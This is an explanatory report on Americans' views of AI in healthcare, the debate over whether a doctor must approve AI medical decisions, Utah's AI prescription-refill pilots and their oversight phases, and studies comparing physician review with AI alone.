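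People also set conditions other than review. Verasight's *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare* reports that in November 2025, 54% wanted to give permission each time their healthcare system used AI for clinical purposes such as diagnosis. Someone can want this choice without wanting to refuse, though it would let them refuse every time.

In Pew's 2022 survey, three-quarters of adults worried more that providers would adopt AI too fast, before fully understanding the risks to patients, than too slowly. Even among people who had heard a lot about AI, 70% felt this way. Yet more people expected AI to reduce medical mistakes (40%) than to increase them (27%). Someone who thinks a tool will be useful but wants it introduced slowly is setting a condition on its use, and it would be odd to call that rejection.

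### Why another poll found patients comfortable with AI in prior authorization

Wolters Kluwer reports that seven in ten patients were comfortable with AI "being used as part of obtaining prior authorizations", while Pew found that only about 43% were open to AI having any part in claims decisions. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the Wolters Kluwer question was about using AI to get an insurer's approval, and Pew's was about using AI in the insurer's decision.

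To get prior authorization, a doctor's office collects the patient's records, fills in the insurer's form and argues that the treatment is necessary. AI could help with all of this, which would probably get the patient an answer sooner. The Wolters Kluwer question was about getting this approval, while Pew asked about deciding claims, where AI could help the insurer refuse to pay. A patient could easily want AI to help with the doctor's paperwork but not with the insurer's decision.

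Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in showing that patients are comfortable with AI in healthcare, but the wording explains the number well enough that there is no need to suspect it. The phrase "as part of" also suggests a small role for AI, and 73% were comfortable with AI in another supporting role, listening to appointments and writing up the notes.

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Wolters Kluwer's *How patients feel about using AI in healthcare* reports that patients were generally comfortable with AI scheduling appointments autonomously. In Pew's survey, fewer than 39% would let AI schedule appointments alone. Wolters Kluwer asked how comfortable people would be with AI acting by itself, whereas Pew let them choose between AI alone and human review. Someone might be comfortable with AI booking an appointment and still prefer that a person check the booking,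 if that option is available and free.

Pew's format may overstate how many people have a considered preference for human review. That option falls between AI alone and no AI, and people without a firm opinion often pick the middle answer. Pew also didn't mention that review takes time or money. Some people who chose it might give it up if it meant waiting another week for a result.

Still, the preference for oversight appears in polls with quite different formats. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* describes both groups as wanting humans to keep control. Among clinicians, 74% expected losing their own clinical skills to be one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI. Opinion polls can't show whether a doctor's review improves AI's decisions.

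### What people do with chatbots

Many Americans already ask AI about their health. Kikuchi and colleagues found that a quarter of adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, in the same June survey in which 60% were uncomfortable with their doctor using AI. Nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful.

Other surveys found similar numbers. In late 2025, Gallup and West Health, a nonprofit that works on healthcare costs, surveyed more than 5,500 adults and found that one in four had used AI for health information or advice (West Health, 2026). According to Guskin and Schreier, the health research organization KFF found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. So personal use of AI for health grew over roughly the same period that Ohio State found people becoming less open to AI in their healthcare.

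In Pew's survey, 25% asked chatbots for a diagnosis and 60% were uncomfortable with their doctor using AI. These may not be the same people, so the results don't establish hypocrisy or show that people's actions reveal what they really think. The two percentages add up to only 85%, so in principle the groups might not overlap at all. They probably do, but the published figures don't show how much.

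Ohio State's results are firmer evidence that some people do both. According to Lindell, 51% had used AI to help make important health decisions without consulting a medical professional, while only 42% were open to AI as part of their healthcare. If both percentages are of all adults, at least 9% used AI this way without being open to it in their care.

The 51% is hard to reconcile with the other surveys, though. It is about twice the share who told West Health and Gallup, a month or two earlier, that they had used AI for health information at all. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) also reports that 62% use AI to help them understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care, while Pew found that a quarter use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Ohio State's percentages may cover only people who use AI, or its questions may have been broad enough to include the AI summaries that appear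 above search results.

For most users, chatbots supplement a doctor. West Health found that more than half use AI before or after seeing one. PBS reports that in a KFF poll from February 2026, about eight in ten adults had asked a health professional for information in the past year, while about three in ten had asked AI. The poll also found signs that some people turn to AI because they are struggling to get professional care. Their use of chatbots may reflect the price of a doctor's visit more than trust in AI.

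Asking a chatbot also leaves the decision with the person who asks, since nothing happens unless they act on the answer. In a sense they are doing the human review themselves, usually without medical training. Gallup reports that 11% of people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days had received advice they believed was unsafe, but that figure leaves out any unsafe advice they didn't recognize.

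The use of chatbots is therefore good evidence that Americans don't reject all use of AI for health, but much weaker evidence about whether they would let AI decide for them. A person who doubts a chatbot's explanation of a rash can ignore it and call a doctor, but a person whose insurer uses AI to deny a claim has to pay the bill or appeal.

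## Should a doctor always have the last word? The two positions

Most Americans who are open to AI in healthcare still want a person to make the final decision, and the country's main medical associations agree with them. But some doctors, investors and technology companies think AI could safely handle certain medical tasks alone, and that a doctor's approval may add cost and delay without improving care. In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot to test this, in which an AI system handles prescription refills. Under the pilot's rules, doctors withdraw from individual decisions in stages if the system does well.

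### The case for requiring a doctor's decision

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" to stress that the technology should assist doctors. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, holds that AI should support doctors' judgment and not displace it, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop."

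The AMA's written policy is a little more flexible than that. Its 2023 principles on AI call for specified points at which a person intervenes, with a doctor stepping in earlier when a mistake could do more harm. This allows less human involvement in low-risk tasks, but doesn't allow leaving people out altogether.

Much of the case for giving doctors the last word rests on responsibility. The state can take away a doctor's license, and doctors usually have insurance that can compensate an injured patient. A doctor who makes the final decision therefore has a strong reason to be careful, and the patient knows whom to hold responsible. An AI system has no license or money to lose, and its developer may never have dealt with the patient.

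This argument is weaker if the doctor has no real chance to catch the mistake. A doctor who approves several hundred AI outputs a day may be blamed for errors that nobody could have spotted at that speed. The AMA doesn't want that either, and its policy since 2019 has been that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm, which will often be the developer.

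Doctors also argue that they know things about a patient that an AI system can't get from the record. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made a similar argument in a letter of 20 April about the state's refill pilot, writing that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making." The prescriber has to adjust doses, look for side effects and check that the medicine still works, according to the board. Without these checks, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. A family doctor may also notice that a patient has lost weight or seems confused, which the patient might never think to tell a chatbot.

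A commentator in the pharmacists' magazine Drug Topics (2026) gave the example of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Doctronic, the AI system in the pilot, can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants a renewal, but a pharmacist can. This is a good argument for measuring blood pressure but not for requiring a doctor, since a doctor who renews the prescription without seeing the patient hasn't measured it either.

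The relationship between patient and doctor also matters. On 18 August 2026 the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework on the role of physicians in the age of AI, Fierce Healthcare reported. It describes human connection and clinical judgment as among the responsibilities that are stable, according to Axios. A refill request may be the only reason a healthy-seeming patient contacts the doctor all year, and it gives the doctor a chance to ask about other things. Supporters of AI would answer that doctors who spend less time on refills have more time for patients who need to talk.

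Another concern is that an AI system can repeat the same mistake across many patients. Doctors tend to make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague or pharmacist may notice that one doctor's prescriptions look odd. If thousands of patients use one AI system that mishandles a rare drug interaction, every patient with that interaction will get the same wrong answer, and each case may look normal on its own. But a developer who finds the fault can correct it for everyone at once, which is much easier than changing the habits of a thousand doctors.

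Finally, patients can't consent to a risk they don't know about, and with a new system nobody may be able to tell them how large the risk is. People who can't find or afford a doctor may also have little real choice about using AI. Whyte, speaking to Axios, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to treat them in the emergency room. Most people would probably say no, but Utah has kept emergency care out of its pilots, so the example doesn't help much in deciding whether AI should renew a cholesterol prescription.

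Some critics of Utah's approach don't think a doctor must always decide. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that the state had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". Bressman and other experts in the story don't oppose AI prescribing, but they want AI to pass tests as rigorous as those doctors face. A system that passed such tests could presumably prescribe.

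### What state laws require

Several states have written parts of this position into law, but their laws are narrower than a general rule that a doctor must decide.

Illinois has one of the strictest laws, a 2025 act that covers psychotherapy. It bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own or conducting therapy with clients, and it requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan AI produces. A Texas law passed the same year allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell their patients they are using it. A second Texas law, in effect since January 2026, requires healthcare providers to disclose their use of AI in a patient's care.

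California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, applies when a clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must include a notice that AI produced it and explain how to reach a person. The notice isn't required if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Review can therefore replace disclosure, even if the review is hurried, though a patient might well want both.

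Utah's 2024 AI law also requires people in regulated occupations to disclose when someone is interacting with AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The same law created the office, which now runs the prescription pilots.

Some states are tightening some rules on AI while loosening others. The second Texas law also set up a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can test AI while the state relaxes certain rules. Arizona and Delaware have also created sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill for a federal sandbox, with waivers of up to ten years. ABC News reports that Wyoming is also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services outright.

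### The case for AI acting alone

The most prominent argument for AI acting alone appeared on 17 August 2026 in JAMA, the AMA's medical journal. In the opinion article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and others argue that generative AI already matches or beats licensed doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.

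Many people who accept this still expect doctors working with AI to do best. Robert Wachter, a physician whose book on AI in healthcare the article criticizes, predicts that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel, Khosla and their coauthors disagree, arguing that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, it also does better alone than with people, because people correcting its errors tend to introduce more of their own.

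This sounds paradoxical, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewing doctor corrects a share *c* of its errors, but also replaces a share *s* of its correct answers with wrong ones. Then

accuracy with review = a + (1 − a) × c − a × s

A doctor's review improves accuracy only if (1 − a) × c is larger than a × s, where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its errors the doctor corrects, and s is the share of its correct answers the doctor spoils. For example, a doctor might correct 40% of the AI's errors and spoil 3% of its correct answers. If the AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, the doctor fixes 80 errors and adds 24, so accuracy rises from 80% to about 86%. As the AI improves, the doctor has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. If the AI is right in 950 cases, the same doctor fixes 20 errors and adds about 28, so accuracy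 falls from 95% to about 94%.

These numbers are invented, and the formula makes two assumptions that favor AI acting alone. It counts all errors equally, but a doctor who prevents one death and causes several harmless delays has helped patients overall. It also assumes the doctor reviews every case in the same way. A doctor who sees only the cases that are difficult for the AI would have fewer correct AI answers to change by mistake.

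The JAMA article also predicts that doctors will become worse reviewers as relying on AI erodes their skills. This could support either position. It makes review less useful, but it also gives hospitals a reason to keep doctors making decisions, so that they retain skills that may be needed when the AI fails.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published in BMJ Digital Health & AI, raises a similar challenge. It points to complex reasoning tasks on which AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI. But it cautions that such tests, like medical licensing exams, don't capture the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

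Critics of the JAMA article give that limit more weight. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution, drawing on medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. Researchers in that field distinguish how well clinicians carry out a process from what happens to patients afterward. All five tasks in the JAMA article are processes, and an AI system could do better on every one without its patients living longer. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), in Nature Medicine, also notes that most studies comparing AI with doctors use simulated or written-up cases. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) argues from real deployments that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors.

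Some people on each side have money at stake, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes that the JAMA authors include Neal Khosla, the chief executive of a health technology company, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. The AMA represents doctors, whose income could fall if AI did some of their work.

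The argument from access and cost requires only that AI be better than whatever care the patient would otherwise get, not that it be better than a good doctor. In its application to Utah, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic pointed out that all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Patients whose prescriptions run out may stop taking the medicine. The company cites estimates that patients' failure to take medicines as prescribed costs the United States $100 billion to $300 billion a year in direct healthcare spending. It doesn't show how much of that comes from delayed refills rather than forgetting, side effects or the price of the drugs.

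Doctronic also wrote that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient. If so, the reassessment the medical board describes should happen with each refill but often doesn't. Requiring a doctor would then give patients less protection than the board's letter implies. This may be the company's best argument, and the board's letter doesn't address it.

Price is part of the appeal. A video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors cost $39 when the company applied, and an AI acne service that Utah approved in October starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). But the savings in doctors' time depend on AI eventually working alone, because the number of available doctors limits how many patients a service can treat as long as a doctor has to approve every prescription. Adam Oskowitz, a cofounder of Doctronic,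 told ABC News that handing routine work to AI could let doctors manage thousands more patients.

### How Utah's refill pilots work

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for one company and one use if the agency that regulates the field also signs. The first waiver period can last up to 12 months. The office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, although its title includes the word "draft". The service launched in January 2026.

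Under the agreement, a patient who wants a refill first creates an account, proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national electronic prescription network. The AI then asks about the condition, whether the medicine is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any lab tests that are due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a refill of 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to the pharmacy.

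It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. The approved list of nearly 200 medicines ranges from vitamin D and allergy pills to antidepressants and blood thinners. A "routine" prescription isn't always low-risk, since the wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding or fail to prevent a stroke.

The AI must pass a case to a doctor if the pharmacy network shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may be having a complication from the medicine. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any AI refill to a Doctronic doctor. After a limited number of refills, patients need to see a clinician in person or by video.

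The original agreement set out three phases of oversight. For the first 250 patients, a doctor had to approve each refill before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI would send the refill and a doctor would check it afterward. After that, doctors would review 5% to 10% of refills each month. The AI would act alone from the second phase on, because prescriptions would take effect before anyone had checked them.

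The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medicines must now separately reach 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance, so good results with vitamins don't count toward advancing blood thinners. Moving to the second phase also requires the office's approval. The state removed two drugs from the list, butalbital for headaches and flecainide for irregular heartbeats.

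Even so, the monthly samples in the third phase could miss a rare mistake. Suppose the AI approved 10,000 refills in a month and made the same dangerous error in ten of them. If doctors reviewed a random 5%, each bad refill would have a 95% chance of escaping review, and the chance that all ten escaped would be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

With a 10% sample, the chance would still be about 35%. Doctors would probably find the error within a few months, and a pharmacist or patient might report it sooner, but some patients would already have taken the medicine.

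A second pilot, run by the company Legion Health, covers maintenance psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. Up to 500,000 Utah residents live in areas without adequate mental health care, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The AI may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions, which allows four disagreements at most, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000.

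These thresholds measure agreement with doctors, not accuracy. A case counts as a success even if the AI and the doctor both overlook an interaction, and as a failure if the AI spots something the doctor misses, at least until someone examines the disagreement. This is a sensible way to check that a new system is no worse than ordinary practice, but it can't establish the JAMA article's claim that AI is better, because it uses the doctor's decision as the standard.

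### The medical board's objection

The licensing board's members learned about Doctronic only after it had launched. In their April letter they recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately, and wrote that people with medical backgrounds should review such proposals in advance.

State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every refill. They also objected that the 11 of 14 board members who signed had bypassed the open meetings law. The point about doctors approving every refill was a fair answer to the call for an immediate halt. It was a weaker answer to the board's main objection, because the later phases would allow refills without a doctor's authorization.

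The state did change some things afterward. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether Doctronic should need access to the health record held by a patient's regular doctor. The State of Utah's slides for the board list stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care, outside checks of the company's data, and clearer terms on liability. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals.

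### What Utah approved in October 2026

On 5 October Utah announced three more pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). All three could ultimately operate without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
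| Doctronic | Refill nearly 200 common medicines | No new prescriptions, dose changes or controlled substances |
| Legion Health | Refill maintenance psychiatric medicines | The same, and no antipsychotics |
| August AI (new) | Refill routine prescriptions | No new prescriptions, dose changes or controlled substances |
| Nolla Health (new) | Diagnose acne and prescribe treatments for the skin | Adults only; no severe acne, pregnancy or oral medicines |
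| Expect Fitness (new) | Assess adult women and design pelvic floor exercise plans | Assessment, symptom screening, exercises and related care only |

Nolla Health's pilot goes furthest, because its AI may diagnose a patient and start a treatment. When an AI refills a prescription, a clinician has already decided that the patient needs the medicine. Nolla's AI works from photographs of the face and structured questions, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes and a doctor checks its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

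According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two doctors must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. The AI can advance only if doctors agree with it at least 95% of the time and it never misses a condition that should have stopped it. Reviews then cover at least 10% of cases, weekly at first and monthly later. After a severe adverse event, the company must notify the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review everything.

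Acne is a sensible place to start, because a wrong cream is unlikely to do lasting damage. The office says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. That is close to the AMA's principle that doctors should step in earlier as the potential for harm rises, but Utah thinks some tasks are safe enough to go ahead without a doctor stepping in beforehand.

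Utah can waive only its own rules, and federal law may still block the pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether federal law allows anyone but a licensed human to prescribe. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That allows the pilots to continue for now, but the FDA hasn't issued a legal ruling, and a future administration could decide differently.

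### Who is liable in Utah

Every AI prescription in Utah carries the name of a licensed doctor, even when that doctor has never seen the case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the doctor approves the prescription either directly or through the protocol set for the AI. An injured patient can still sue, including for malpractice. Companies must have insurance that covers the AI's mistakes, or enough money to insure themselves, and they can't use their terms of service to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

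The office also maintains that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement. The written standards may still exist, but in the agreement the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the AI, as long as the doctor is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient.

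So an injured patient might win compensation but be unable to get the doctor disciplined for signing. This arrangement could be reasonable, since taking away a doctor's license over a decision the doctor never saw would be harsh. But it weakens the idea that a doctor whose name is on the prescription remains responsible in the usual sense. In practice, the company and its insurer would carry most of the responsibility.

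It is also unclear how courts would decide a malpractice suit. They usually ask whether a doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have in the same situation, but that test is hard to apply when the doctor wasn't involved. The patient could instead argue that the AI was a defective product, but one wrong answer doesn't prove a defect. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls the pilot a significant departure from how states have traditionally controlled medical practice. Judges have had few comparable cases to draw on.

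### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree about how accurate AI is compared with doctors, and better evidence could narrow that disagreement. That evidence would have to measure outcomes for real patients on each task separately, because an AI system that manages blood pressure better than most doctors might still be poor at working out why someone is dizzy.

How well a doctor catches the AI's errors depends on more than the doctor's own accuracy. A doctor who is less accurate than the AI overall could still be a useful reviewer if the two make different enough mistakes and the doctor can tell which of them is wrong when they disagree. Even a doctor who is more accurate than the AI could review poorly after approving two hundred correct answers in a row.

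Evidence about AI's accuracy won't settle who should be responsible for harm. One person could accept that AI makes fewer mistakes and still want each mistake to be the responsibility of someone who could lose their license. Another might be satisfied if a company pays promptly and fixes the fault. Utah's rules are closer to the second view, but they keep a doctor's name on the prescription.

The two sides also disagree about whether patients may choose. A rule that a doctor must approve every prescription applies even to an informed adult who would rather have a cheap answer from an AI system tonight than an appointment in six weeks. Supporters of the rule doubt that patients can judge the risk, or that those without a doctor are choosing freely. If AI became the normal way to get routine care, patients who wanted a doctor might instead have to pay extra for one. In Utah's pilots, patients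 must agree to use the AI and can ask for a human clinician at any time.

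## Does a doctor's review make AI's medical decisions better?

On written test questions, doctors do better with AI than without it, but AI alone often does better still. Researchers have rarely compared AI alone with AI under a doctor's review in the care of real patients. The large trials instead test whether AI helps clinicians. The clearest success so far is in breast cancer screening, where a radiologist still looks at every image.

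To find out whether a doctor's review is worth having, researchers must compare doctors who use AI with the AI alone. Comparing doctors who use AI with doctors who don't answers a different question, which is whether doctors should have the AI. The same study can find good results on one comparison and bad results on the other.

### Doctors and AI on written questions

A dermatology study from August 2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues), gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the guideline and textbook passages it cited, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

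The AI's own answers were right about 87.5% of the time, which follows from the study's counts of who was right before and after.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| AI wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

So the physicians fixed 31 of the AI's errors and added 67 of their own. In terms of errors, the trade-off behind the JAMA article's argument for AI acting alone is

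errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

In this study, the AI's error rate (*e*) was 12.5%. The physicians corrected about 34% of its errors (*c*) and changed about 10% of its right answers to wrong ones (*w*), so the error rate after review was 17.4%. That is much lower than the physicians' 29.2% error rate when working alone, but higher than the 12.5% they would have had by accepting all of the AI's answers.

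These physicians ended up with more wrong answers from trusting the AI too little than from trusting it too much, which is the more common worry. In 67 cases, the AI was right and the physician's final answer was wrong. In 61 of those, the physician started with a wrong answer and still had a wrong answer after seeing the AI's correct one. Physicians gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI only 17 times.

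The test favored the AI in some ways. The AI could search guidelines and a textbook, while the physicians had to answer from memory. The test also included only questions for which the AI's search had found enough relevant material, less than half of the original set. Multiple-choice questions contain the facts needed to answer them, so the physicians had no chance to notice something about the patient that the AI didn't know.

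However, the AI system used a fairly weak model, Llama-4 Scout, because clinics can run it on their own computers. With GPT-5, the same system answered 93% of the larger question set correctly, and GPT-5 is already more than a year old.

The AI did worse on open-ended questions drawn from recent case reports, answering 62% correctly with Llama 4 and 80.5% with GPT-5. Chanda and colleagues didn't give those questions to the physicians, so it's unknown whether their review would have helped more there.

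*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

Since then, doctors seem to have become better at using AI, or the AI has become easier to use. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a later GPT-4 trial in which physicians improved modestly on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors get some AI training. The 12-point gain in the dermatology study is much larger than the two-point gain in 2024, though the tests were too different to compare directly. Doctors with AI did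 not beat the AI alone in either study.

How the AI presents its answer also affects doctors' accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment on radiology cases, a standard AI answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, though either gain could have been due to chance. But the format of the advice made a large difference overall, so a poor result for one version of AI assistance doesn't mean another version won't do better.

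### How good a reviewer has to be

A doctor's review can add more errors than it removes, even when the doctor catches most of the AI's mistakes. In a hypothetical example, an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong (*e* = 5%). The doctor fixes 30 of those errors (*c* = 60%) but wrongly overturns 38 of the 950 right answers (*w* = 4%). Errors rise from 50 to 58, or from 5% to 5.8% of cases.

If the doctor wrongly overturned only 1% of the right answers, review would add about 10 errors instead of 38, and the error rate would fall to about 3%. The break-even point is

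w = e × c / (1 − e) = 0.05 × 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 3.2%

When the AI is usually right, a good reviewer mostly needs to leave it alone.

By the same equation, a reviewer is useful only when the AI's error rate is above *w* / (*c* + *w*). For the physicians in the dermatology study, that threshold is about 24%. If they kept correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones at the same rates, their review would reduce errors with an AI that was wrong in a third of cases and add errors with one that was wrong in a tenth. In practice the rates would probably change, since people treat a tool differently once they know how often it fails.

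Even the doctor who fixed 30 errors and added 38 would have reduced the total harm if the errors fixed were, on average, at least 27% worse than those added. This is quite plausible for prescription refills. Wrongly sending a refill can injure someone, while wrongly holding one back usually means a delay. (The delay isn't harmless, though, if the patient runs out of a blood thinner.)

### The first results from Utah

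Utah's refill pilot could eventually test this on real patients, but the figures so far come from its first phase, in which a doctor approves every refill.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the pilot's first five months. Of every 100 renewal requests, Doctronic's AI recommended approving 72 and passed the other 28 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, on the other 9%. They thought 69% of the cases the AI sent to a doctor did need one, and that it had been too cautious with the rest.

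A second doctor then reviewed the disagreements. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise that figure, because nobody rechecked the renewals the first doctor had approved, and another doctor might have objected to some of them.

In about two-thirds of the disagreements (6 of the 9 percentage points), the second doctor thought the renewal was fine. If the second doctors were right, review held up two justified renewals for every one that needed holding up. That might be worthwhile if the remaining cases were dangerous, but they seem not to have been. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that Doctronic had rated the disagreements reported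 so far as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst.

These numbers have serious limits. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem the AI hadn't asked about.

Even taken at face value, agreement of 91% or 97% isn't especially high. Legion Health's psychiatric refill pilot needs more than 98% to leave its first stage.

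At that point, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. The lack of incidents is reassuring about the service as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the safety of the AI alone because a doctor had authorized every refill.

The AI may also change after the evaluation. Doctronic's cofounder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more refills, now that doctors have judged many of its referrals too cautious. This would make the service more useful, but it could also let through more refills that a doctor should have seen. The five-month figures would then no longer describe the system patients were using. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford has similarly warned that companies may significantly change an AI tool after its adoption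 without facing the same scrutiny again.

Doctronic's earlier evidence also concerned how often its AI agreed with clinicians. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a 2025 company study of urgent care by video or phone, in which the AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four of five cases and a matching treatment plan in 99%. A wrong diagnosis can still lead to the right treatment, since many minor illnesses need similar care. But the study covered new complaints, so it is weak evidence about decisions such as when to renew a heart medicine.

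### Trials with real patients

The largest trials of chatbot-style AI in ordinary care took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training and aren't doctors. As the clinical officer types up the visit, a tool called AI Consult checks the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the officer, who must read the warning but can ignore the advice.

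Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits to clinicians who had the AI tool with visits to clinicians who didn't, 39,849 in all. Physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When Penda called patients afterward, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

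In a later trial at the same clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because patients were split so unevenly between the groups, with one clinic supplying 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. But the estimate was imprecise, and the data were consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

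Expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan in clinicians' notes appropriate when the clinician had used the AI. There are several possible reasons why this didn't clearly help patients. Most people who come in with a cough get better whatever the clinician does, and with a failure rate of about 2%, there were few failures left to prevent. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. The model they tested, GPT-4o, is also now old.

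*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this as a general problem with medical AI trials. Researchers can measure outcomes closely tied to the AI, such as the quality of a note, or outcomes such as death, which matter more to patients but also depend on many other factors.

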